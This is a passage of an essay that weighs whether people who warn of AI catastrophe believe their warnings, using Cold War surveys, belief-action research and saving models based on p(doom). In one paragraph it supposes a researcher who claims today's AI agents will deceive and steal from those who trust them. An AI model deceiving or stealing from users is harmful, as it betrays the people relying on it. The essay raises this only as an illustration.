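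The blogger's claim is about a whole group, so if it were true it would be stronger evidence than a claim about one person. If fifty sincere people each had a 10% chance of making a large sacrifice, and decided independently, the chance that none would is about one in 200. But Coxon resigned six months after the blog post, and the list of changed lives that puzzled the reader of Thing of Things contains other counterexamples. A critic who makes this argument needs to count the people who have made sacrifices and compare that number with what he would expect from sincere people.

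### When inaction is strong evidence

Boarding the plane was damaging because sincere people almost never do it. For a critic to say the same of someone's failure to act, five things should be true:

1. The act would help the person if the belief were true.
2. It is cheap, and the person is able to do it.
3. It works even if nobody else joins in.
4. Most people who sincerely held the belief would do it.
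5. No other motive explains why the person has not done it.

A precaution that is likely to work, requires little sacrifice and would bring a large benefit can be worth taking even for someone who thinks the danger is unlikely, so anyone who skips it must think the danger very unlikely or have some other reason. This reasoning assumes that people do what is worthwhile for them, though, and weak-willed people often don't. A critic therefore also needs to know how sincere believers behave and what else might explain this person's inaction.

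Staying off the plane meets all five conditions. Few acts that critics demand of people who fear AI catastrophe meet even the first three. Giving up a pension frees some money to spend but doesn't make anyone safer. A bunker is no use against extinction. Campaigning might help, but one more campaigner rarely makes the difference, and anyone who won a bet on extinction would be dead before they could collect. The belief is unusual because, if it is true, people can do hardly anything on their own to protect themselves. That makes it hard for critics to show insincerity by pointing to conduct, and hard for honest people to prove through conduct that they mean what they say.

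Silence raises a similar problem. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, which models silence probabilistically, argues that people often stay quiet because what they want an audience to believe conflicts with an outside constraint, such as the need to be accurate. In those cases, silence implies that they don't believe what they would like to say. Bloom's professor presumably wanted people to take his forecast seriously, and saying "I stopped saving years ago" would have helped. That he didn't say it is some evidence that it wasn't true. But he may also have disliked discussing his finances with a stranger, and even if Bloom confirmed that he had a pension, he could conclude no more than the calculation above allows.

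### Can defenders always find an excuse?

The obvious objection is that defenders can always find another motive. If a worried researcher has a pension, they can say it is for her children. If she has no children, they can say her employer matches the contributions, and if it doesn't, that she is hedging or hasn't got round to cancelling. No conduct could then count against her, and a claim of sincerity that nothing could disprove would be worth very little.

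The objection is right that a defender shouldn't invent motives freely. A good test of a proposed motive is whether it predicts anything else. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a man who has just watched a coin land heads six times in a row and asks to win blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he asks for the reverse. If he mistakenly thinks a run of heads makes tails more likely, he evidently prefers blueberries, and an economist can use this to predict what he will pick at a shop. An economist who assumes instead that he just likes betting on a change can explain his choices equally well but learns nothing about which berries he likes.

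The excuses for a pension can be tested in the same way. If the researcher saves only because her employer matches her contributions, she should contribute no more than the employer will match. If she is hedging against being wrong, she should prefer savings she can withdraw early. If she never got round to cancelling, she should be equally careless about her other finances. A defender whose excuse fails these tests should stop using it, and one who needs a different excuse for every act should become less confident that any of them is true.

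Defenders also have to apply the same standard to conduct they like. If Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested is evidence that he was sincere, then staying until they vest must be at least slight evidence against the sincerity of a colleague who says the same things. One choice can be much stronger evidence than the other, as with the large sum, but they can't both be evidence of sincerity. In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. Sabotage would surely have alarmed him too. A defender makes the same mistake if he takes a resignation as proof of sincerity and a decision to stay as proof of a deeper commitment.

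Critics can also discount conduct that doesn't fit their view. Some called Coxon's colleagues insincere for staying in the industry and Coxon insincere for leaving it, attributing his resignation to self-promotion. He may have had that motive, but a critic who would attribute any sacrifice to a desire for publicity is no longer using conduct as evidence.

### What defenders should concede

Some conduct would be evidence that people do not believe their own warnings, and defenders should say so in advance. If an executive tells legislators that the risk of extinction is 25% and privately assures investors that it is negligible, he is misleading one of the two groups, unless he changed his mind in between. Private messages in which a campaigner calls the danger a useful story for fundraising would be even stronger evidence, because they bear directly on what she believes.

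Conduct should also count heavily as evidence when someone claims extreme confidence but makes an expensive bet on the distant future. For example, a man with no dependants might say that extinction within ten years is 99% likely, yet give up income he badly wants now in exchange for a payment in twenty-five years. He has no employer contribution or tax relief and can't withdraw the money early. By his own figures he has at most a one in a hundred chance of collecting, so the payment would have to be worth about a hundred times what he gave up. He probably doesn't believe the 99%, though he might sincerely believe the risk is 30%.

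Conduct is a better test of belief when a warning is about present-day systems. Suppose a researcher says today's AI agents will deceive and steal from anyone who trusts them, but gives one unsupervised access to her own email and bank account. She could easily refuse it access without anyone else's cooperation, and doing so would protect her. Convenience might explain some of her choice, as it explains why security experts reuse passwords, but listeners should be noticeably less confident that she believes her warning. Her choice would be weaker evidence about whether she fears much more capable future systems.

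An executive might say publicly that humanity needs a certain law to avoid extinction while quietly paying lobbyists to defeat it. He can't excuse this by saying that one person's restraint achieves nothing, because he is spending money to make the extinction he warns of more likely. He might object only to the bill's wording, but then he should be able to show the amendments he asked for.

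## Do people who sincerely expect disaster change how they live?

The more common ordinary lives are among people who sincerely expect disaster, the less an ordinary life counts against someone's sincerity. Nobody has measured how common they are among people who fear AI catastrophe, but psychologists and economists have studied people who expected other disasters. The largest group is the American public during the Cold War. By 1983, most Americans told pollsters that they would probably not survive a nuclear war.

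### Living with the bomb

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, opens by comparing the average American facing the threat of nuclear war to a friend with a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer. The friend believes she can do nothing to change the odds. She rarely worries, joins no organisations and carries on with her normal life, which some people call brave and others call denial.

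In surveys, people in a Pittsburgh sample put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske combined the two beliefs and concluded that people were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. The median answer at the Summit on Existential Security was lower, at 25%, though it covered disempowerment as well as death.

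Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing" about the threat of nuclear war. About 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most never wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a group campaigning for one. They also said they seldom worried about nuclear war. Fiske did not think this was irrational, provided they were right that their own activism would change nothing. She warned her readers, many of them campaigners, not to confuse the size of the event with anybody's chance of affecting it.

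Two small groups did act, and Fiske compared their beliefs with everyone else's.

| | Ordinary citizen | Antinuclear activist | Survivalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | No | Yes | No |
| Would they survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| How often do they think about it? | Seldom | Several minutes a day | Probably often |
| What do they do? | Support a freeze when asked | Write to politicians, give money | Build shelters, store food |

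Antinuclear activists were only somewhat more opposed to nuclear weapons than other people, and studies disagreed about whether they thought war more likely. They stood out because they often thought about the subject and believed citizens could prevent a war. Survivalists thought war relatively likely but reported little worry, since they expected to live through it.

People who shared a belief could also draw opposite conclusions from it. One group of researchers sorted respondents by their attitude to nuclear war. Those they called hedonists thought war highly probable and took this as a reason to enjoy themselves now. Those they called altruistic fatalists thought it quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. Critics who say that anyone expecting catastrophe would spend their savings and stop working are describing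 only the hedonists.

In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and dozens of research teams measured its effects. Viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival. Both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more than before, apparently because of the publicity around the film, but the increase faded after several weeks. The film did not measurably change how likely people thought war was or which policies they wanted. It did not prompt a large volume of mail to the White House or Congress. Some people phoned antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

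Many of the studies that Fiske reviewed were unpublished conference papers, and some used samples of college students. Later research has improved on them less than one might expect. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles published since the end of the Cold War. They described a field with renewed interest but no coherent research community, which was only beginning to move beyond isolated studies.

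### Fear of war and saving

Saving is a better test of belief than political activity, because each household can change its saving alone, while most people do little beyond voting on any subject. The economist Joel Slemrod suggested that a greater threat of nuclear war makes people less willing to put off spending, because they expect a shorter future. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he tested this by adding measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the American saving rate.

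Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, compiled a series of polls on the public's expectations of nuclear war alongside a measure of expert opinion from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. However, many other things that could have affected saving also changed over those decades, and national data cannot show whether the people who feared war were the ones who saved less.

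Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, addressed the second problem with telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who professed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. They also had less favourable changes in actual savings and planned to save less. The relationship held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences between respondents. These controls matter because a gloomy person might both expect war and manage money badly.

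These results contradict the blogger's claim that everyone who expects the end of the world lives exactly as before. Fear of nuclear war made Americans less likely to save, though it took a survey to notice the change. Many frightened people must still have gone on saving.

The best-known case is Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In the late 1950s he joined RAND, a research institute close to the US military, where he and his colleagues believed they were "working to save the world". According to Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, Ellsberg writes that he doubted they would succeed, so strongly that he did not pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. He did what critics say a sincere believer would do, though he lived to 92. The story is sometimes told about RAND's analysts in general, but this account concerns only Ellsberg.

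However, people may save less for reasons other than fear, and economists expect people who fear losing their income to save more. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026) found the reverse, using a national survey from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after adjusting for differences in income and other characteristics.

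The economists at the Boston Fed suspected that worried workers might already be short of money or expect to be soon. Respondents who could afford less than they could a year earlier were about twice as likely again to expect to save less. The survey asked about saving plans and jobs, not actual saving or catastrophe. The result still matters to critics who look for signs of belief in household accounts, because a worker who cuts her pension contributions may fear extinction or may be behind on the rent.

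### Certain death and possible death

People at risk of Huntington's disease face something closer to a personal forecast of disaster. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age and has no cure. A person with an affected parent normally has a 50% chance of having inherited the mutation, and a genetic test can show whether they did.

Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey published two papers in 2013 on people at risk of Huntington's disease. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* found that few people took the genetic test before they had symptoms. Those who had not taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as those about retirement, as if they did not have the disease. People with confirmed Huntington's behaved quite differently. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital, and Health Investments* compared people who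 had started with identical risks and then learned whether they carried the mutation. The carriers completed less education and job training. The researchers estimated that a 10% shorter life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 4%.

People reorganise their lives when they are sure they will die early, but often do not when the chance is as high as one in two. This counts against Bloom's professor, because someone who really was 99% sure of dying within ten years would be closer to a confirmed carrier than to an untested relative, and carriers change their plans. A person who puts AI catastrophe at 20% is closer to the untested relatives, whose retirement plans reveal little about their risk.

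The comparison is imperfect, and its flaws help both sides. A laboratory result is far more authoritative than a chain of arguments about future machines, so a person who argues himself to 99% has some reason to hedge. But the untested relatives tended to be more optimistic than their 50% risk justified, rather than calmly accepting it and living normally. Oster and her colleagues explained this with a model in which people hold overly hopeful beliefs because such beliefs are pleasant to live with. A critic can fairly suspect something similar of a person who announces a high p(doom) and plans for old age. He may be honest in public about what the arguments imply but privately expect something milder.

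### Most beliefs guide action weakly

Economists find a similarly loose connection between belief and action in ordinary financial decisions, so the fact that people can't bear to think about catastrophe is probably not the whole explanation.

In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio and colleagues surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard and matched their answers to their accounts. Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. Under the textbook formula, the difference should be about 6 points for a fairly cautious investor who expects shares to vary by 20% a year (0.01 / (4 × 0.2²), where 4 measures the investor's dislike of risk). The link was stronger among investors who paid more attention to their accounts and were more confident in their beliefs.

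One explanation, offered by Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, is that many people have no expectation until someone asks for one. They surveyed 3,017 American households on subjects from a list of 30 that economists often study, and after each answer asked whether the respondent had held even a rough expectation before the survey. About 60% had one about inflation, but only 41–45% had one about the stock market. Among people who had recently traded shares or planned to, 33–40% had no stock market expectation. Only around half of respondents under 65 had already formed an expectation about whether they would die before that age.

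In an experiment by Andre and colleagues, respondents said what return they expected from the stock market and how much of £10,000 they would invest in it. Each extra point of expected return went with only 0.82 points more in shares. The link was roughly 80% stronger among people who had formed an expectation before the survey. Even for them it must have been weak, since no group could be 80% above the other and also far above the average of both. (If the groups were the same size, the figures would be about 1.05 and 0.59.)

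People without a prior expectation were also more easily influenced. Before asking for a forecast, Andre and colleagues mentioned in passing a return of either 2% or 20%. The higher number raised forecasts by 4.9 points among these respondents and by 2.6 points among the rest. In another experiment, they varied the default portion of a £100 investment held in shares. Starting at 80% instead of 20% raised the portion respondents finally held in shares by 29 points among people without a prior expectation and by 15 among those who had one. Outside these experiments, people without expectations about returns were more likely to keep the default investments and contribution rates in their retirement plans.

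Many workers never chose their pension contributions. Their employer enrolled them, and the payments continue until they opt out. Having such a pension is therefore weak evidence of what a worker expects in 2050.

The same research gives reasons to be careful in interpreting the beliefs people report. Gallup found at the end of 1983 that 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, a figure that had fallen to 29% by 1989. But when Gallup offered words instead of numbers in 1983, about half called nuclear war within ten years fairly or very unlikely, and only about a quarter called it fairly likely. A world war need not be nuclear, though most Americans assumed that it would be. Andre and colleagues also note that people who answer 50% may often be unsure which number to choose. Some of the 52% probably had no idea how likely a war was. A member of the public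 who gives a 50% chance of AI catastrophe may be equally unsure, and that answer is not a reason to expect her to live differently.

### How a sincere belief can do so little

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what to call a view that a person sincerely professes but rarely acts on. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler reserved "belief" for what a person accepts on reflection and coined "alief" for a more automatic state that triggers feelings and habits. In one of her examples, visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they tremble because part of the mind is responding to the drop. A researcher who fears AI could be the opposite case. He believes that disaster may come, but his daily routine, from his commute to his children's homework, accustoms him to feeling safe.

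Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel, speak and reason in a range of ways, and that a person can have some of these dispositions without the others. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he discussed people who sincerely judge that all races are equally intelligent but show in their everyday reactions that they expect less of some. He described them as in between believing and not believing. If some people who warn of AI catastrophe are in the same position, the question of whether they really believe it has no yes-or-no answer. It would be better to ask which of the dispositions they have, for example whether they reason from the danger when they give advice.

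Critics get more support from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he distinguished intuitive beliefs, which people act on without effort, from reflective beliefs, which they hold apart from most of their other thinking. His best-known example is Pizzagate, the 2016 rumour that senior Democrats were running a child abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. Many people said they believed it, and some left the restaurant a one-star review. One man, Edgar Maddison Welch, went there with a rifle to free the children and found none. Mercier argued that the others would have felt driven to act as Welch did if they had held the belief intuitively, and he took their one-star reviews as evidence that they had not.

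Mercier argues that most people who claimed to believe Pizzagate, the theory that children were being held captive in a pizzeria, did not act as if they believed it. His argument is convincing in that case, because rescuing the children would have been urgent and possible. A neighbour with good evidence of such a crime would at least keep ringing the police and the newspapers, and even a believer who thought the police were complicit could have done more than complain about the pizza. There is no comparably obvious way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so Mercier's argument counts against a worried person mainly when they pass up something that plainly would help.

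Researchers have documented the same gap for longer in religion. The sociologist Mark Chaves argued in *Rain Dances in the Dry Season* (2010) that decades of research had shown people's religious ideas to be only loosely connected to each other and to what they do, and to be more present to them in some situations than in others. His title refers to the observation that people perform rain dances as the rainy season approaches, not in the middle of the drought. Chaves used the term "religious congruence fallacy" for assuming, without evidence, that belief and conduct fit tightly together. The blogger who argued that nobody truly believes in God made this assumption about heaven and then about the singularity.

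The philosopher Neil Levy disputed the conclusion that such states are not beliefs. In *Belie the Belief?* (2018), he distinguished beliefs that guide action automatically from those that do so only when a prompt brings them to mind. On his account, both are genuine beliefs because both function as beliefs when active. A churchgoer may be more honest on a Sunday, just after a sermon, but her faith is no less real on a Thursday. Levy's account fits the reaction to *The Day After* well. For a few weeks, publicity kept nuclear war in mind, and some people looked for something to do. When the publicity faded, people thought about nuclear war less, although their estimates of the danger had not changed.

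Levy's account gives less of an excuse to some people who warn of AI catastrophe. In Fiske's review, activists stood out because they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day. A researcher who works on AI risk thinks about it for most of the day, so he cannot easily say that he forgot. If the danger still influences none of his decisions, Levy's account does not explain why.

### Excuse or indictment?

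Defenders can use this evidence to excuse the people who warn of AI catastrophe. In a 1983 survey, half of Americans put the chance of world war within ten years at 50% or more, and most expected to die in a nuclear war. They kept their jobs, married and had children. Few people would now call them hypocrites, or conclude from how they lived that the missiles were harmless. In 1948 C. S. Lewis told readers who wondered how to live in an atomic age to go on working, reading and bathing the children, since they were always going to die anyway. If that was a respectable way to live under the threat of nuclear war, people who fear AI can defend living the same way.

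Critics can fairly reply that ordinary Americans had not toured the country warning of nuclear war. Antinuclear activists are a better comparison, and they did act on their belief, but their efforts were modest and aimed at preventing the war. Some had only written to Congress and given a little money. By that standard, a person who warns about AI acts consistently with the warning if she puts real effort into reducing the risk, whether or not she saves for retirement. The case is weaker for someone who only gives talks about the risk, though talking may be his way of reducing it.

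A harsher reading of the same evidence is that most professed beliefs are shallow, including those of people who warn of catastrophe. This would clear them of lying, but it would also make their estimates less useful to others. If a scientist made up his 20% on the spot, as Andre and colleagues saw people do during a survey, and would have said 10% after a different opening question, a listener has little reason to rely on it. "Nobody acts on their beliefs" is therefore a dangerous defence, because it weakens the testimony of the people it defends.

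Many of the p(doom)s that people give when pressed are plausibly shallow. This is implausible for Yudkowsky, who has defended his conclusion in print for nearly two decades, or for a researcher who changed careers because of the risk, since they formed their expectations long before anybody asked. Their ordinary pensions need some other explanation, and the studies suggest several, including habit, defaults and the sense that no private precaution would help. All of these are compatible with having thought carefully about the risk.

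Averages from the general public may also be too lenient a standard for people who warn of AI catastrophe. In the studies by Giglio and by Andre, the link between belief and action was stronger among people who had thought about the question beforehand, paid attention or felt confident. People who publish their p(doom) tend to have all three traits, and many of them recommend acting on probabilities. So critics can reasonably expect somewhat more of them than of a household that has never thought about the stock market.

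## Should someone who fears AI catastrophe stop saving or decide against children?

Someone who assigns a probability to AI catastrophe can estimate how much less she should save because of it. For most of the probabilities people give, she should save a little less. The decision about children is harder, because the reasons for having them don't depend on a benefit decades away and because a couple who put off having a child may not be able to have one later.

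### Turning a p(doom) into a chance of retiring

A pension pays out only if the saver lives to draw it, so she needs to know the chance of catastrophe before she retires. Most published p(doom)s cover some other period. Take a 35-year-old who plans to retire in 30 years and puts the chance of catastrophe before 2100 at 25%, the median answer at the Summit on Existential Security. Suppose that the danger is the same in every year from 2026 to 2100, and that a catastrophe would make her savings worthless. The yearly danger is a hazard rate, meaning the chance that the event happens in a given year provided it has not happened yet. If h is the hazard rate, then

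(1 − h)^75 = 0.75

which makes h about 0.4%. Her chance of getting through the 30 years to retirement is (1 − h)^30, or about 89%. She probably runs a risk of similar size of dying from an illness or accident before then, and few people think that makes a pension foolish.

The even spread is only a convenient assumption. Many worried people expect the danger to peak when AI first outperforms humans at most work, which they think will happen fairly soon. If the whole 25% falls before she retires, her chance of reaching retirement drops to 75%, the lowest it can be with a p(doom) of 25%.

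### How much less to save

Economists often study saving with a model of two periods, here work and retirement. The saver earns an income Y while working, saves s of it, and lives on s afterwards. In this version her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, so each doubling of her spending adds the same amount. She has no reason to prefer the present except that she may not reach the second period, which she does with probability p. (This p is a chance of survival, so it falls as her p(doom) rises.) She chooses s to make

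ln(Y − s) + p × ln(s)

as large as possible. One more pound saved costs her 1/(Y − s) in satisfaction now and adds p/s in expected satisfaction later. At the best s the two are equal, and solving for s gives

s / Y = p / (1 + p)

With log utility the interest rate does not affect this share, so the model can ignore it.

Under the formula, someone sure of reaching retirement should save half their income, but hardly anybody does. The model gives retirement as much weight as all of working life, though real retirements are shorter and cheaper. Giving retirement a smaller weight w changes the share to wp / (1 + wp). The last column below uses a weight of one ninth, which describes a person who would save 10% of her income if she expected no catastrophe.

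| Belief about catastrophe | Chance of reaching retirement in 30 years | Share of income saved, equal weights | Share saved by someone who would otherwise save 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 25% by 2100, the same risk each year | 89% | 47% | 9.0% |
| 25%, all before retirement | 75% | 43% | 7.7% |
| 95% by 2100, the same risk each year | 30% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 95%, all before retirement | 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
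| 99% within ten years, no risk after that | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

Someone with a p(doom) of 25% who would otherwise save £500 a month would save between £385 and £450. A critic who saw from her bank statements that she was still saving for retirement might conclude that she did not believe her own estimate, even though she had adjusted for it exactly. This fits research on the Cold War, in which economists needed surveys and statistical controls to find that fear of nuclear war reduced saving.

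Above a 90% probability of catastrophe, the model makes a prediction that an outsider could check. Someone who is 95% sure that the end will come before she retires should have cut her pension to a tenth of its normal size or less. Bloom's professor, at 99% within ten years, should be saving almost nothing. If he was paying into a pension and a college fund at the ordinary rate, he was not behaving as the model predicts.

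He might still have an answer, because the share worth saving at extreme values of p depends on the shape of the utility curve, and some people dread poverty more than log utility implies. If satisfaction is −1/c instead of ln(c), where c is spending, and savings earn no interest, the share of income saved in the version with equal weights is √p / (1 + √p). That is 18% instead of 5% at p = 0.05, and 9% instead of 1% at p = 0.01. At p = 0.89 the choice of curve hardly matters, since the share is 49% instead of 47%. So a very cautious believer in near-certain doom might keep up a modest pension, though at p = 0.01 he would save less than a fifth of what he'd save if he felt safe.

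The model leaves out several things that affect saving. People save for illness, redundancy and a deposit on a house, all of which may come long before any catastrophe. They may have a state pension or expect to inherit. An employer's contribution or a tax break can make a pension the cheapest place to keep money they would have saved anyway. Money might or might not still be useful after a catastrophe that took power away from humans without killing them. And in the model, the only use for money now is enjoyment, although a worried person could also spend it on reducing the risk.

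### Extinction compared with one's own death

Defenders often say that a worried person is saving for her children. That makes sense if she expects only her own death, because her heirs can spend the money. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows why this explanation fails if she expects everyone to die.

The model has two yearly risks: m, the chance that a given person dies, and M, the chance that humanity ends. A selfish person treats both risks alike, so she values satisfaction one year from now at (1 − M)(1 − m) of satisfaction today, and discounts later years in the same way. If she instead cares about her descendants as much as herself, and her family's size stays constant, births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. The risk m then drops out, and she values satisfaction next year at 1 − M of satisfaction today.

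Suppose m is 1% and M is the 0.4% worked out above. The selfish person gives satisfaction 30 years away about 66% of the weight of satisfaction now, and would give it 74% if there were no risk of extinction. The devoted parent gives it 89%, and would give it 100% without that risk. This parent would have reason to stop saving for her family if she expected extinction, but not if she received a terminal diagnosis. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a higher perceived risk of extinction should make people at least as impatient as an equal increase in their personal risk of death, and more impatient if they care about later generations.

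This helps the critic, but how much depends on M. Growiec and Prettner cite an average yearly discount rate of about 33% in experiments on individuals and about 5% in models of whole economies. Adding 0.4 percentage points to either would be hard to notice, but adding the 37 points a year implied by the professor's forecast would not. Their paper is also purely theoretical and has no data on what people do when their estimate of M rises.

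They call the result a paradox because a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They allow one exception, for an intervention that people believe would lower the risk. This exception covers more cases than they suggest, since anyone who pays to prevent extinction presumably believes that the payment helps. A woman who stops paying into her pension and gives the money to AI safety research is saving less for an old age she may not reach and also trying to make it more likely that she reaches it.

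### When AI is a reason to save more

Most people who fear AI catastrophe expect AI to transform the economy if it doesn't kill them, which would change what their savings are worth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled households that expect AI to take over all human work at an uncertain date. On that date, the income workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. In the main version of the model, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more of the AI labour.

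Every household therefore has a reason to be rich before the date arrives. Maresca modeled how households would behave if they believed either of two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus. In the model, they begin by saving around 80% of the economy's output, and the interest rate on a one-year loan reaches 10% or 16%, depending on the forecast, compared with about 3% without the race for wealth. Because all the households save the same amount, none gets ahead of the others, despite giving up years of spending.

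Maresca calls the savings rates in his model extreme, and they clearly don't describe real households. The Boston Fed's survey found that workers who feared losing their jobs to AI expected to save less. The direction of the effect still matters, and it depends on who the model assumes will benefit from AI. When Maresca removed the race for wealth, so that AI made everyone richer without favouring the rich, his households saved less than usual and ran down their capital for the first five to twelve years because they expected to be better off later. His model leaves out existential catastrophe, so it covers only futures in which a pension could pay out.

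The two-period model can hold both ideas if the saver expects some income in retirement that does not depend on her savings. Call that income y, and let savings earn no interest. With equal weights she then saves (pY − y) / (1 + p), or nothing if that is negative. Three savers show what can happen (the numbers are invented):

| Saver | Chance of reaching retirement | Other income in retirement, as a share of present income | Share of income saved |
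|---|---|---|---|
| Expects nothing unusual | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| Fears catastrophe, and expects AI to abolish jobs and state pensions if people survive | 75% | 0% | 43% |
| Expects AI to make everybody comfortable | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The most frightened of the three saves the most and the most cheerful saves nothing, so an observer who took low savings as a sign of fear would rank the three backwards.

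Elon Musk has said that saving for retirement won't matter because AI will create a world of abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Fortune). In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026), who also calls herself an AI optimist, replied that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics and noted that she keeps money in an index fund.

A rule of thumb on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, falls between the positions of Musk and Maresca. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* advises readers to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and to save that fraction of what they would otherwise save. For someone who saves a modest share of her income, this is close to the formula above, which makes saving nearly proportional to p. But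 the rule treats savings as useless in every world with transformative AI, because people there will be either dead or rich. A woman who thinks extinction 25% likely and transformative AI 80% likely before she retires would save 20% of the normal amount under this rule, and at least 75% in the two-period model.

The post concedes that governments might not provide a basic income, or might provide one that the reader finds too small. It therefore suggests saving somewhat more than the rule says, and more again for people who expect AI to take their job soon or whose employers match contributions generously. It argues against rushing to spend the rest on lifetime ambitions, as people who expect the end are often told to do, because those things will become cheaper if transformative AI goes well, and because money is most useful before a catastrophe to someone who wants to prevent it. The post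 recommends giving much of the money away.

### What worried people do with their pensions

Some prominent people do what critics say a sincere believer would. Nate Soares, who puts the probability of AI catastrophe above 95%, told The Atlantic that he does not put money into his 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, because he does not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still around. His remark combines Musk's reason for not saving, automation, with Soares's, catastrophe, and his pension alone would not show which mattered more to him.

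Soares's choice is close to the model's prediction for someone as confident as he is, which was a tenth of normal saving or less. The difference between that and saving nothing is small for someone who has a salary now and may have other savings.

One Londoner described on the EA Forum a conversation with an AI alignment researcher at a party in 2022. The researcher said that nobody in his organisation put more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. He was cheerful about this and about his research. The Londoner, who later guessed his own p(doom) at 20%, spent the following weeks wondering whether to pay less into his own pension.

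Several readers replied that they did pay into their pensions. One added, half-joking, that anyone working to reduce catastrophic risks could think of a pension as a performance bonus, since it pays out only if the work succeeds. By early 2024, another reader regretted every contribution he had made, because Google and OpenAI had just shown systems that he thought were ahead of schedule. His best guess about when powerful AI would arrive had not changed much, but he could no longer easily imagine it taking decades, which was the case his pension was meant for.

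A 2022 LessWrong discussion, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, contains a wider range of answers. One contributor had spent his twenties living as cheaply as possible to retire early, and had started to spend his money. Another saw no point in retirement planning and recommended sitting in the sunshine. A third still planned to work an ordinary job, retire early and then do something useful about AI safety. He knew this might be too slow, but the thought of having no nest egg made him anxious. He had also allowed himself a trip to Thailand. A contributor who put the chance of an acceptable outcome at about 94% kept a broad index fund in case society survived but did not look after people who had lost their jobs.

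An Indian doctor gave the fullest answer. He thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties, but he was still saving and planning to emigrate. He reasoned that what he did with his money would not matter if AI killed everyone or solved everything, so he was preparing for the outcome in between, where AI put people out of work for years and poor countries could not afford to support them. He was also avoiding medical specialties that took more than ten years of training.

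These people are a selected sample. They answered a question about how AI had changed their lives, so people whose lives had not changed had less reason to reply. The Londoner wrote about the party because the answer had startled him, and Wong was writing about people his headline calls doomers. Nobody knows what fraction of worried people have cut their pension saving, or by how much. The accounts do show that some people act on the belief, while others hold it but save anyway and can usually explain why.

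### Planning for the worlds that survive

The doctor's reasoning is common among people who worry about AI. Savings are useless if the world ends, so a saver should plan for the case where it doesn't. Mowshowitz similarly thinks worried people should save most of what they would otherwise have saved, and should call it building up assets instead of saving for retirement, because money could be valuable in a crisis long before they are old. He adds that the pleasure of spending more now fades quickly, and that even the shortest forecasts he has seen leave enough time for people to suffer the consequences of reckless spending.

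Planning only for the worlds where we survive is the wrong way to decide how much to save. It would have Bloom's professor save at the normal rate for the 1% of worlds in which he survives, although he could never enjoy the money in the other 99%. The formula p / (1 + p) takes account of both. The chance of surviving strongly affects how much to save, but the kind of savings to hold depends only on what the surviving worlds look like. A person who says "I plan for the worlds where we live" has explained her choice of investments, but she has explained how much she saves only if she thinks those worlds reasonably likely.

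A pension is also less of a commitment to the distant future than critics assume. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early by paying a 10% penalty and the tax due, and that after a modest number of years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. Other forum users mention Roth accounts, into which Americans pay money that has already been taxed. Savers can withdraw their own contributions at any time, so one commenter argued that a Roth beats an ordinary savings account even for somebody certain that the world will end by 2030. Saving in accounts like these is therefore weak evidence of what a person expects in 2056. Many pensions in other countries are much harder to withdraw from early, and a worried person who chooses to put extra money into one has more to explain.

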